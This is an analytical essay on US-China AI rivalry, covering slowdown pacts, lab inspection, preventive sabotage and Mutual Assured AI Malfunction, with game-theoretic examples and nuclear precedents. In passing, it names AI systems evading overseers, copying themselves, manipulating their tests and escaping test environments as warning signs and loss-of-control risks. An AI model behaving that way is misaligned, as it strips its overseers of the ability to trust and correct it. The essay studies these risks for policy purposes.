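Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China need not wait for better relations to reach an agreement on AI. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) in effect describes a trust dilemma. The two governments will not agree soon on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, but neither gains if an AI system copies itself, evades its overseers or helps someone cause a biological disaster.

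Wagman would therefore negotiate when to slow down, rather than the general speed of AI development. The two sides would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or sudden jumps in computing power. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, each side would slow or pause particular kinds of work. Perfect checking is impossible, so the pact would only have to make cheating likely enough to be detected, and the consequences serious enough, that each side is better off keeping the agreement.

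The payoffs from the earlier illustration, with no safety cost, can be used to test this. Each side gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it hurries alone, 2 if both hurry and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose each side has a chance d of detecting that its rival is hurrying alone in time to catch up, in which case both get 2. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p + 2d(1 − p), while hurrying is worth (3 − d)p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above (2 − 2d)/(3 − d).

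The table's last column repeats the calculation for an aggressive state, which values hurrying alone at 5 and so prefers it to joint restraint.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence an ordinary state needs | Confidence an aggressive state needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | It always hurries |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

Wagman's claim holds in this example. Good detection replaces most of the trust that restraint would otherwise require. It also restrains a state that wants to dominate, which reassurance alone could not do. This works without fines or sanctions, because a state caught cheating loses the advantage it hoped to gain.

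The result depends on catching the cheat in time. If AI systems were improving themselves within weeks, inspectors might discover a breach only after the cheat's lead was decisive, and the honest side would get 0. This is a reason to place the brakes early, as Wagman does.

Some of Wagman's warning signs are also much easier to check than others. A rival can estimate computing power from data centres and electricity use, and can test a released model's skill at hacking. But only someone inside a laboratory can see how much of its research is done by AI, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence on this from METR's public report.

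The pact also depends on both governments believing that they could lose control of AI. Wagman assumes that neither wants this, which is surely true, but a leader who thinks it will never happen has little reason to slow down. Trump dismissed such warnings in September. The agreement on an incident channel suggests that his administration takes accidents somewhat more seriously than he did then, though a channel is a much smaller commitment than a pause.

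### Is it already possible to monitor a slowdown in China?

Wagman points out that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem between rival states. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading laboratories. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and question employees, but could not change anything. Its central claim is that this needs no new technology, since AI companies already record most of what happens on their systems.

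Inspectors could then check compliance with quite detailed rules. They could look at the jobs using the most computing power to see whether AI systems were running research on their own, or compare a model's abilities before and after the last stage of training. To find hidden projects, governments would compare the number of chips manufacturers had made and sold with the number in declared data centres, then check the result against satellite images and electricity records. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

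Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, takes the opposite view of the nuclear precedent, arguing that the superpowers could agree on limits only after they had built the technology to verify them, and that AI needs the same investment first. The two sides partly have different situations in mind. Inspectors with full access to a laboratory would need little special equipment, while governments that refused such access would need devices that could check a rival's work without revealing its secrets.

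Neither country has yet offered foreign inspectors that kind of access. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers enforceable agreements politically unworkable for now. It argues that China cannot accept outsiders seeing confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, published research and spying, so inspectors would reveal little that a determined state could not get. But a company that tolerates some leakage may still refuse to give a rival government a complete, organized copy.

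The comparison with warheads also makes the plan look more workable than it is. Inspectors can count warheads, but a Chinese inspector in California would have to judge whether an experiment was forbidden research. A state that wanted to cheat could keep the sensitive work out of the logs, or move it to an undeclared site with enough chips to matter but too few to stand out. Better chip records would make this harder. Nobody knows yet how often inspectors would catch cheating, and in the example above, the trust each side needs depends on that rate.

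Monitoring a slowdown in China is therefore possible in principle, but no one has tried it. The closest anyone has come is METR's work inside Anthropic, though Anthropic invited METR in and both are American. A first exchange of inspectors could cover one data centre in each country and one rule, such as a limit on the computing power that AI systems may use for research without human approval. If either side refused even that, the other would learn something about its intentions, although an honest government might also refuse for fear of spies.

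## Why might a state sabotage a rival's AI project?

A government that cannot inspect a rival's laboratories, and does not believe what the rival says about them, may consider preventive sabotage, which means damaging an AI project before it produces a decisive advantage or a dangerous system. Mistrust makes sabotage more tempting, but a state may have a reason for it even if it thinks the rival's leaders are honest and mean no harm.

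### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

War harms both sides, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two reasons why they sometimes fail. One is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms. The other is the commitment problem. A settlement may suit both sides today, but if one side will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it, the other side cannot rely on it.

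An example with invented numbers, based on Fearon's model, shows how this can lead to war. Two states divide a stake worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the stake is worth 10 in total. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything, and the war costs each state 1. Fighting is therefore worth 10 × 0.5 − 1, or 4, to each. Splitting the stake evenly for ever is worth 5, so both would prefer that.

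Now suppose that one state's chance of winning a war will rise to 80% next year and stay there. From then on, fighting will be worth only 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1 to its rival, so the rising state can take 90% of the stake every year without provoking a war. The most it can offer to avoid war now is the whole of this year's stake. Its rival would then get 1 this year and 0.9 from all the later years, or 1.9 in total, which is less than the 4 it would get by fighting now. The rising state would gladly promise an even split forever, but next year it would have no reason to keep that promise.

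With these numbers, the declining state should fight if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise above 57%. It should accept even a rise to 80% if its losses from a war would exceed 4, provided the rival gives up that first year's stake. Its losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than that. A state would lose much less from sabotage than from war, so it might sabotage a rival that it would not dare to invade.

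The two states in Fearon's model know each other's motives perfectly, and both want to avoid war. The declining state fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even though it does not expect an invasion. Evidence that the rival's leaders are decent would not solve the problem, because almost any government would use the extra bargaining power.

Fearon illustrates this with the First World War. German leaders in 1914 were alarmed by the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise never to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have given way and Russia would have kept pressing. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to take the risk. In 1939 Finland refused to give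 the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union went to war for them.

A state about to gain a decisive advantage in AI would be an extreme case of a rising power. Once it had the advantage, it would be almost certain to win a war, and nobody could punish it for breaking a promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

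Fearon also describes how a rising state can remove its rival's reason to attack by limiting its own strength or letting the rival gain too. For example, European powers that won territory sometimes let others take territory as compensation.

### Preemption and prevention

A state acts preemptively when it strikes first because it believes a rival is about to attack. It acts preventively when it strikes because a rival is growing stronger, even though the rival is not planning an attack.

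Fearon compares preemption to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Neither can trust a truce, and they cannot build trust through repeated dealings because the one who is cheated dies. This is worse than a trust dilemma, in which neither would shoot a man he knew to be peaceful. Fearon thinks two states in a pure trust dilemma could usually settle it by talking.

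Fearon found little sign that real leaders have reasoned, like the gunslingers, that one side would always want to attack. European governments did not conclude this even in July 1914, despite their faith in striking first. Preventive motives seem to be more common. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Sabotaging an unfinished AI project is preventive, although the LessWrong essay uses the word "pre-emptive". A pre-emptive strike responds to an imminent attack, and a government can look for signs of one, such as troops at the border or missiles being fuelled. A government considering preventive sabotage has to forecast what a rival's project will be able to do in a year or two, and what the rival will then want. American agencies got a simpler forecast badly wrong in the late 1950s, when they overestimated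 how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have.

### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the prospect of preventive sabotage could keep the great powers from racing to superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

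Their argument starts from two levels of military power that a superintelligence might give its owner. At the lower level, a state could overpower its enemies but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. At the higher level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down whatever an enemy fired.

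According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that develops superintelligence would probably do so by having AI recursively improve itself without human researchers, which the paper calls an intelligence recursion. In the paper's example, a developer builds one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and makes 10,000 copies of it. If this speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development takes a year, and rivals have little time to respond.

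Hendrycks and colleagues consider two ways a rival's project to build superintelligence could end. Either the rival keeps control of it and every other state's survival depends on the rival's goodwill, or the rival loses control and everyone is in danger. They think losing control is highly likely in a recursion run at full speed, and they expect governments under pressure to accept the risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a risk of losing control above 10%.

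A state has a reason to stop a rival's AI project if it distrusts either the rival's intentions or its safety practices. Governments have considered similar steps before. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but never did so. The Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

AI projects are also easy to disrupt. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and make it hard to add more chips later. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it, and rivals could attack during construction or threaten something else the owner valued.

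A state that understands all this should expect its rivals to disable any bid for dominance before it succeeds, so it should not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence can hold without a treaty, as long as every state recognises its position. They are inconsistent about whether it holds yet, writing in one place that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers and in another that it may soon exist.

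Both fears that MAIM depends on are present in China. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. At the same time, the country's internet regulator was warning about advanced models that escape the closed environments where developers test them. Neither statement shows that China is considering sabotage.

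### Would cheap safety remove the motive?

The argument for MAIM does not depend on how much time or money safety takes. Suppose a state considers domination by its rival as bad as a runaway AI. It thinks the rival has a 50% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and, if it keeps control, an 80% chance of using it to dominate others. The state then puts the chance of disaster at 90%, with 50% from loss of control and 40% from domination. If researchers found a way to guarantee control without extra time or money, the chance of disaster would still be 80%.

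If a state put the chance of domination at 10%, perfect and free safety would reduce the total risk it saw by much more, from 55% to 10%. That would remove most of its reason for sabotage, but hardly any of the more suspicious state's. The commitment problem makes the higher estimate more likely, because a state may expect any sufficiently powerful rival to dominate it, even if it thinks well of the rival's present leaders.

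The same mistrust leads Hendrycks and colleagues to reject a voluntary pause. They argue that armies want the abilities a pause would forbid, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would continue its work for fear that the other was doing so in secret. Like Katzke and Futerman, they also reject a national project to build superintelligence first. They want states to restrain one another with threats, keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and continue competing in ordinary economic and military uses of AI.

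### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible actions against a rival's project from mildest to most dangerous, in what strategists call an escalation ladder.

| Step | What a state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns about the rival's AI projects |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades the rival's work or steals its models |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts data centres or their power supply |
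| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or the power plants that serve them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens things unrelated to AI |

They expect the lower steps to be enough and say that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They recommend that states improve their cyberattack capabilities, so that a government facing a dangerous project would not have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles.

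Secret sabotage can stop a project, but it cannot deter a rival that blames the failure on bad luck. To be deterred, the rival has to know beforehand that others are able and willing to sabotage its project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, called "Threat of Sabotage", and suggests that it may arise by default. States might actually escalate, or the threat alone might lead them to police themselves and avoid provocative projects. Either way, stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it.

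### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to stay stable on its own, so they propose that governments tell one another in advance which projects they would act against and what each step of escalation would mean. A state hit by a limited cyberattack would then be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with many missile silos, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. It also recommends that governments prevent chip smuggling, because deterrence works only on leaders who weigh the consequences.

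Transparency matters most for preventing mistaken sabotage. A data centre that answers customers' questions can look much like one training a superintelligence, and a nervous rival might sabotage the wrong one. This threat gives a state with a harmless project a reason to accept inspections, to show that it is harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting. An AI could read the code on site and report only whether the owner was following the rules, whereas a human inspector would inevitably learn secrets. The researchers call the idea speculative, and a suspicious government would also have to trust the AI inspector.

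They want the standoff to be temporary. They hope trade and growing wealth will improve relations until the powers can develop superintelligence together, slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before any attack has taken place, and perhaps years before the project is complete, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Limited sabotage would also do less damage than a failure of nuclear deterrence, which would destroy cities. The rival would lose time and computers, although it may retaliate.

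The threat of sabotage is in one way easier to believe than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A government whose cities have already been destroyed gains little by destroying the enemy's, so an attacker might hope that it would not retaliate. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project benefits immediately, because it removes the danger that worried it. But it is harder to tell when to carry out a threat of sabotage, because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Each state has to decide for itself when a rival has gone too far, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize agreeing on the thresholds in advance.

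Both kinds of deterrence require the rivals to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach a similar understanding not to fortify giant data centres. Critics doubt that states would accept this, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects were well protected, the only remaining threat would be missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also sees an advantage in mutual deterrence, because it slows both states, whereas a state in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

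Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks, and compare themselves to the strategists who analysed mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But they do more than describe an existing situation, because they recommend that states prepare cyberattacks on AI projects.

### Can a state prove that it would show restraint?

MAIM deals with the commitment problem by trying to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince its rivals beforehand that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival ("trampling"). Patell and Guest doubt that AI can give anyone such power, but a rival that believes it can might still start a preventive war.

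Their model has two states. The stronger one is about to acquire a decisive advantage, and it is either restrained, so that it would gain nothing by trampling the other, or aggressive. It knows which it is. The weaker state knows only the odds. They act in this order:

1. The stronger state sends a signal of restraint, which carries a cost that it chooses.
2. The weaker state sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
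3. If there is no war, the stronger state gains its advantage and decides whether to trample the weaker one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a preventive war loses each side 20, the weaker state loses 100 if it is trampled, and an aggressive state gains 50 by trampling it. If the stronger state sends no signal, the weaker one should attack whenever it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to be aggressive. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when the stronger state bears the loss from signaling.

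| Signal | When the stronger state pays | Can it reassure? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | At once, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Yes, on the same condition |
| Sunk cost, such as money already spent on making AI obey agreed rules | At once, whatever it does later | No |
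| Installment cost, such as the yearly upkeep of that work | Later, whatever it does | No |

If breaking a pledge would cost the stronger state 60, even an aggressive state would have a net loss of 10 from trampling its rival, so it would keep the pledge. The weaker state would not need to know which kind of rival it faces. If breaking the pledge would cost only 30, an aggressive state would make the pledge, wait until it had the advantage, and then break the pledge for a net gain of 20.

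Spending money in advance does not help a state prove that it is restrained, because an aggressive state is willing to spend more. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, since avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50. It can therefore match any payment a restrained state would make, and once it has paid, trampling is as attractive as before. Kydd's advice that a peaceful state should take steps too risky for an aggressor works less well here, because an aggressor that expects a decisive advantage risks little by pretending to be peaceful until it has one.

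In one special case, a signal can reveal which kind of state is sending it. An aggressive state may be so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could not use. If the penalty were large enough, this state would refuse to make the pledge, which would reveal that it was aggressive. The weaker state would then attack, so the signal would not prevent the war.

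### Why the penalty is hard to make large enough

Patell and Guest identify a difficulty that the basic model leaves out, which is that power changes how much a penalty matters. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Leaders who break promises usually damage their reputations, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a hostile government, and other countries could do little to a state that dominated them.

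The second difficulty is that leaders and their aims change. A restrained government may lose an election, or grow more ambitious as domination comes within reach. With the numbers above, Patell and Guest calculate that if the penalty is too small to deter an aggressive government, the weaker state should attack when it sees more than a 20% chance of such a change. A penalty of 60 would also deter a government that turned aggressive later, unless its leaders came to value domination at more than 60.

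Deposits avoid relying on reputation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. But someone would have to decide how many chips were enough, and a state with overwhelming power might seize them back. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that would automatically disable valuable American assets after an American first strike. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool, and rivals would have to be sure that the United States was not building other weapons without these restrictions. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures now.

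They are more hopeful when the weaker state is unsure of the danger. Suppose the weaker state sees a 40% chance that its rival would trample it if it could. If it is certain that AI will give the rival that power, it should attack, since 40% is above the 20% threshold. If it sees only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the rival would get it, the risk falls to 10%, and it should wait. The stronger state then has to keep that estimate below 20%, which is much easier than proving that it can be trusted with unlimited power.

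Several modest measures together might do this. The American government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over a first strike. Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules on weapons designed by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

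## Would the threat of sabotage calm a race or speed it up?

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect the threat of sabotage to convince every power that rushing to build superintelligence would fail. Critics expect the same threat to make states hide their projects, fortify them and try to finish them sooner. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the original proposal, and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to the critics in September 2025.

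Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most complaints about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are really objections to racing to superintelligence. Any state that came close to superintelligence would frighten its rivals into considering an attack, even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. Advance warnings, agreed escalation steps and inspections would at least make that situation less chaotic. A fair test of MAIM therefore compares it with a world where frightened states have none of these arrangements.

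### Could a state see a rival's progress in time?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can watch each other closely enough. He points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms, new model designs and better use of data, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence agencies could report it, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories.

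A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project. In Arnold's example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

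Mistrust makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the large projects a state watches are real bids for dominance, and that its spies raise the alarm over 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the alarms are then correct, so a state that acted on every alarm would sabotage two harmless projects for each dangerous one. If the state wrongly assumed that half of its rival's projects were bids for dominance, it would be 90% sure that any given alarm was correct.

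Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden leaps make conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that any such race would create fear, but their proposal also encourages states to prepare cyberattacks on AI projects. A state with a cyberattack ready can more easily act on a false alarm, so these preparations may lead to a needless cyberattack, though they may also prevent a missile strike in a different crisis.

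### Where would the line be?

A red line is an action that a state has said it will punish. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested drawing one at intelligence recursion, when thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this is the last moment a rival could react. If the recursion took only days or weeks, the rival might not notice it in time.

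A developer could also approach the point that would provoke sabotage in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Companies that build a better programming assistant also get a better AI researcher, because the skills overlap. They often cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable by giving it better tools.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive the attack would have to be. If a state misjudged the line, rivals would warn it with a small act of sabotage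 before anything worse happened.

Vague threats work in some cases, but the examples involve acts that are easy to recognise. A government that shuts down another country's power grid knows that it did. AI research has been automated more gradually. Even METR, with staff inside Anthropic, found the automation hard to judge, and a foreign intelligence agency would find it harder.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a leading model. Rivals could see either far more easily. But a line there would also stop a great deal of useful AI work, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want ordinary competition in AI to continue. It is difficult to see how a line could be both clear and permissive enough to allow that.

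### Does the threat cost a racing state anything?

In March 2025, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a credible threat of sabotage might still fail to deter a state from continuing its project. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one that presses on and has its project wrecked by a rival, so it may as well try.

Suppose a state values success at 100 and finishing the project costs it 10. The table shows how high the chance of successful sabotage must be before the state does better by giving up. In the second row, the state thinks that if it has no superintelligence of its own, there is a 50% chance that its rival will secretly build one and dominate it, a loss of 100.

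| What the state expects of its rival | Sabotage destroys only the project | Sabotage also does 50 of other damage |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will hold back | 90% | 60% |
| There is an even chance that the rival will secretly build superintelligence | 93% | 70% |

The objection is sound when sabotage harms only the project, because few saboteurs could be 90% sure of success. Wider damage makes the threat much stronger, but it also brings the two states closer to war. In both cases, mistrust makes a state harder to deter, because giving up no longer seems safe.

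Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might also choose slower, less alarming methods to avoid interference. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its data centres, other states would have proof of its hostile intentions.

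Slowing a race is a more modest and more plausible aim than deterring one. The claim that fortifying a data centre proves hostility is much weaker, because the threat of sabotage could itself lead a state to fortify. A state might also fortify because it wanted to dominate others, but treating fortification as proof of this assumes the worst.

### Could the project recover or go into hiding?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether any country will gain a decisive lead. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States and could probably steal the files that contain an American model. They also think an AI project could survive an attack. Its owners could rebuild a damaged data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread the work over many sites or put it underground. Abecassis adds that developers who noticed a corrupted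 training run could restart from their last good copy of the model.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. They also note that projects are vulnerable now because the largest need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, their security is lax, and other states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

Both sides could be right about different periods. A reader of Oscar Delaney's work calculated that if training a given model becomes about three times cheaper each year, a run that costs a billion dollars today will cost about four million in five years. A project of that size would be easy to hide. Sabotage would then be most effective in the first few years, and governments would have to use the delay to arrange something more durable.

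If no country can gain a decisive lead, countries have much less reason to sabotage each other. But a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain one may still attack.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

A state may not dare to sabotage a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

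Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), adds two difficulties. The United States seems to have no way of knowing whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carries a nuclear warhead, so a strike on a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war. Washington may also think a Chinese threat is a bluff, because China has often issued "final warnings" and then done little.

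Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change. In 1930, the idea that two countries could keep the peace by threatening to destroy each other would have sounded absurd. They also say intelligence agencies need no new doctrine to spy on a rival's AI companies or prepare cyberattacks on its data centres, because that is already their job. In their view, secret sabotage can also deter, since a developer may fear it without knowing who would be responsible.

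Their argument is convincing for spying and hacking but much less so for missile strikes. This is a problem for MAIM because governments are most willing to carry out the attacks that a project can most easily survive.

Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States leads. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. By these estimates, the chance of all three is about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, and one reader of the review thought that 70% was far too high, because ageing party leaders would find the danger outlandish and Chinese technology companies would always report that they were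 keeping up.

### How fear of sabotage feeds a race

A state that expects sabotage has good reason to keep its project secret, protect it and finish it quickly. Its rival then sees guarded buildings, researchers who have dropped out of public view and a hurried schedule, all of which it would also expect to see in a bid for dominance. Even if neither state seeks dominance, the rival may respond by preparing more sabotage, which gives the first state more to fear.

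Arnold thinks states would also spread false information to make their progress look slower than it was. A rival that discovered the deception would have little reason to believe anything else it heard. Each state might then conclude that the other was about to attack its project and decide to attack first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes RAND's researchers, who warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also thought states would have a reason to move faster, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack.

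Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could reject MAIM by hardening its data centres, promising massive retaliation and deliberately making its progress hard to judge. They call this risky but say it would keep open the option of a decisive American victory. China would have good reason to fear a government that did this, even if that government only wanted to protect its companies.

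Jervis explained that ordinary defences usually make the security dilemma milder, and Mueller says much the same about AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Most measures that protect data centres give their owner little offensive power, so they should not alarm a rival much. Under MAIM, the same measures would alarm the rival, because its security would depend on being able to attack those data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that even rumours of hardening could raise fear.

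Under this policy, governments would also leave valuable technology exposed. One recommendation Delaney draws from the case for MAIM is that companies should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses, although Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous models away from them.

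### Could the same fear lead to inspection?

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect fear of sabotage to persuade states with harmless projects to admit inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments will not hurry to build systems for checking on one another without a pressing reason. They think suspicious states might accept a pause if each could detect cheating and stop it.

Abecassis calls this reasoning circular because a state has to know which project to threaten before it can demand inspection, and without inspection it may not know. It could threaten something else, such as the rival's wider economy, but that would be blackmail, which states tend to resist. However, satellites can find a very large data centre without its owner's help, so a state could begin there. The objection is stronger for small or hidden projects.

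In another example with invented numbers, a state thinks its rival has a 5% chance each month of wrecking its project if the project is secret, and a 1% chance if it is open to inspectors, because inspection would mostly reassure the rival.

| Type of project | Monthly chance of successful sabotage | Chance that the project survives to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, 24 months | 5% | 29% |
| Secret, 12 months | 5% | 54% |
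| Secret, 6 months | 5% | 74% |
| Open, 24 months, and the rival is reassured | 1% | 79% |
| Open, 24 months, and the rival still has doubts | 3% | 48% |

The threat of sabotage can push a state toward either openness or speed, depending on whether openness would protect its project from sabotage. A secret project does better the faster it goes, even if safety work takes no resources. An open and careful project does best of all if the rival believes the inspectors' reports, but if the rival remains suspicious, the state would have done better to hurry in secret. Inspectors also learn where a project is most vulnerable, which would help a rival that decided to attack anyway.

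### Osirak, Stuxnet and Iran

States have been sabotaging one another's nuclear programmes for decades. Open attacks have been relatively rare, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which surveyed the cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered it. Any lesson from these attacks therefore rests on a handful of cases.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes the common view that the raid kept nuclear weapons from Saddam Hussein. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, he argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, so its loss may not have delayed Iraq much. According to Reiter's figures, as given in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), the Iraqi programme then grew from 400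 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The work also became secret, with Hussein letting international inspectors confirm that the reactor was gone while his scientists worked elsewhere.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed conclusion. The attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but it also forced the country onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon ten years later, when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

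Osirak fits the critics' prediction that sabotage leads to secrecy and greater effort. It also counts against the idea that openness protects a project, since Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors were already visiting the reactor when Israel bombed it. But Israel did not offer to leave the reactor alone if Iraq accepted stricter checks, as MAIM's supporters would want. Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which could explain some of the increased effort.

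Other scholars share Reiter's doubts about preventive attacks. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, treated Osirak as a warning about miscalculation. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva reports that such strikes "generally fail", but it is citing Reiter's own conclusion, so it isn't independent support. In one counterexample, Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it.

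Covert sabotage has a mixed record as well. The Stuxnet worm was a technical success, but Abecassis notes that it probably affected only about 11% of the enrichment machines it could have reached. Iran went on enriching uranium, but in 2015, after years of sabotage, sanctions and threats of attack, it accepted strict limits and inspections. This supports the claim that pressure can lead to inspection, although Iran also wanted the sanctions lifted. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then expanded its programme.

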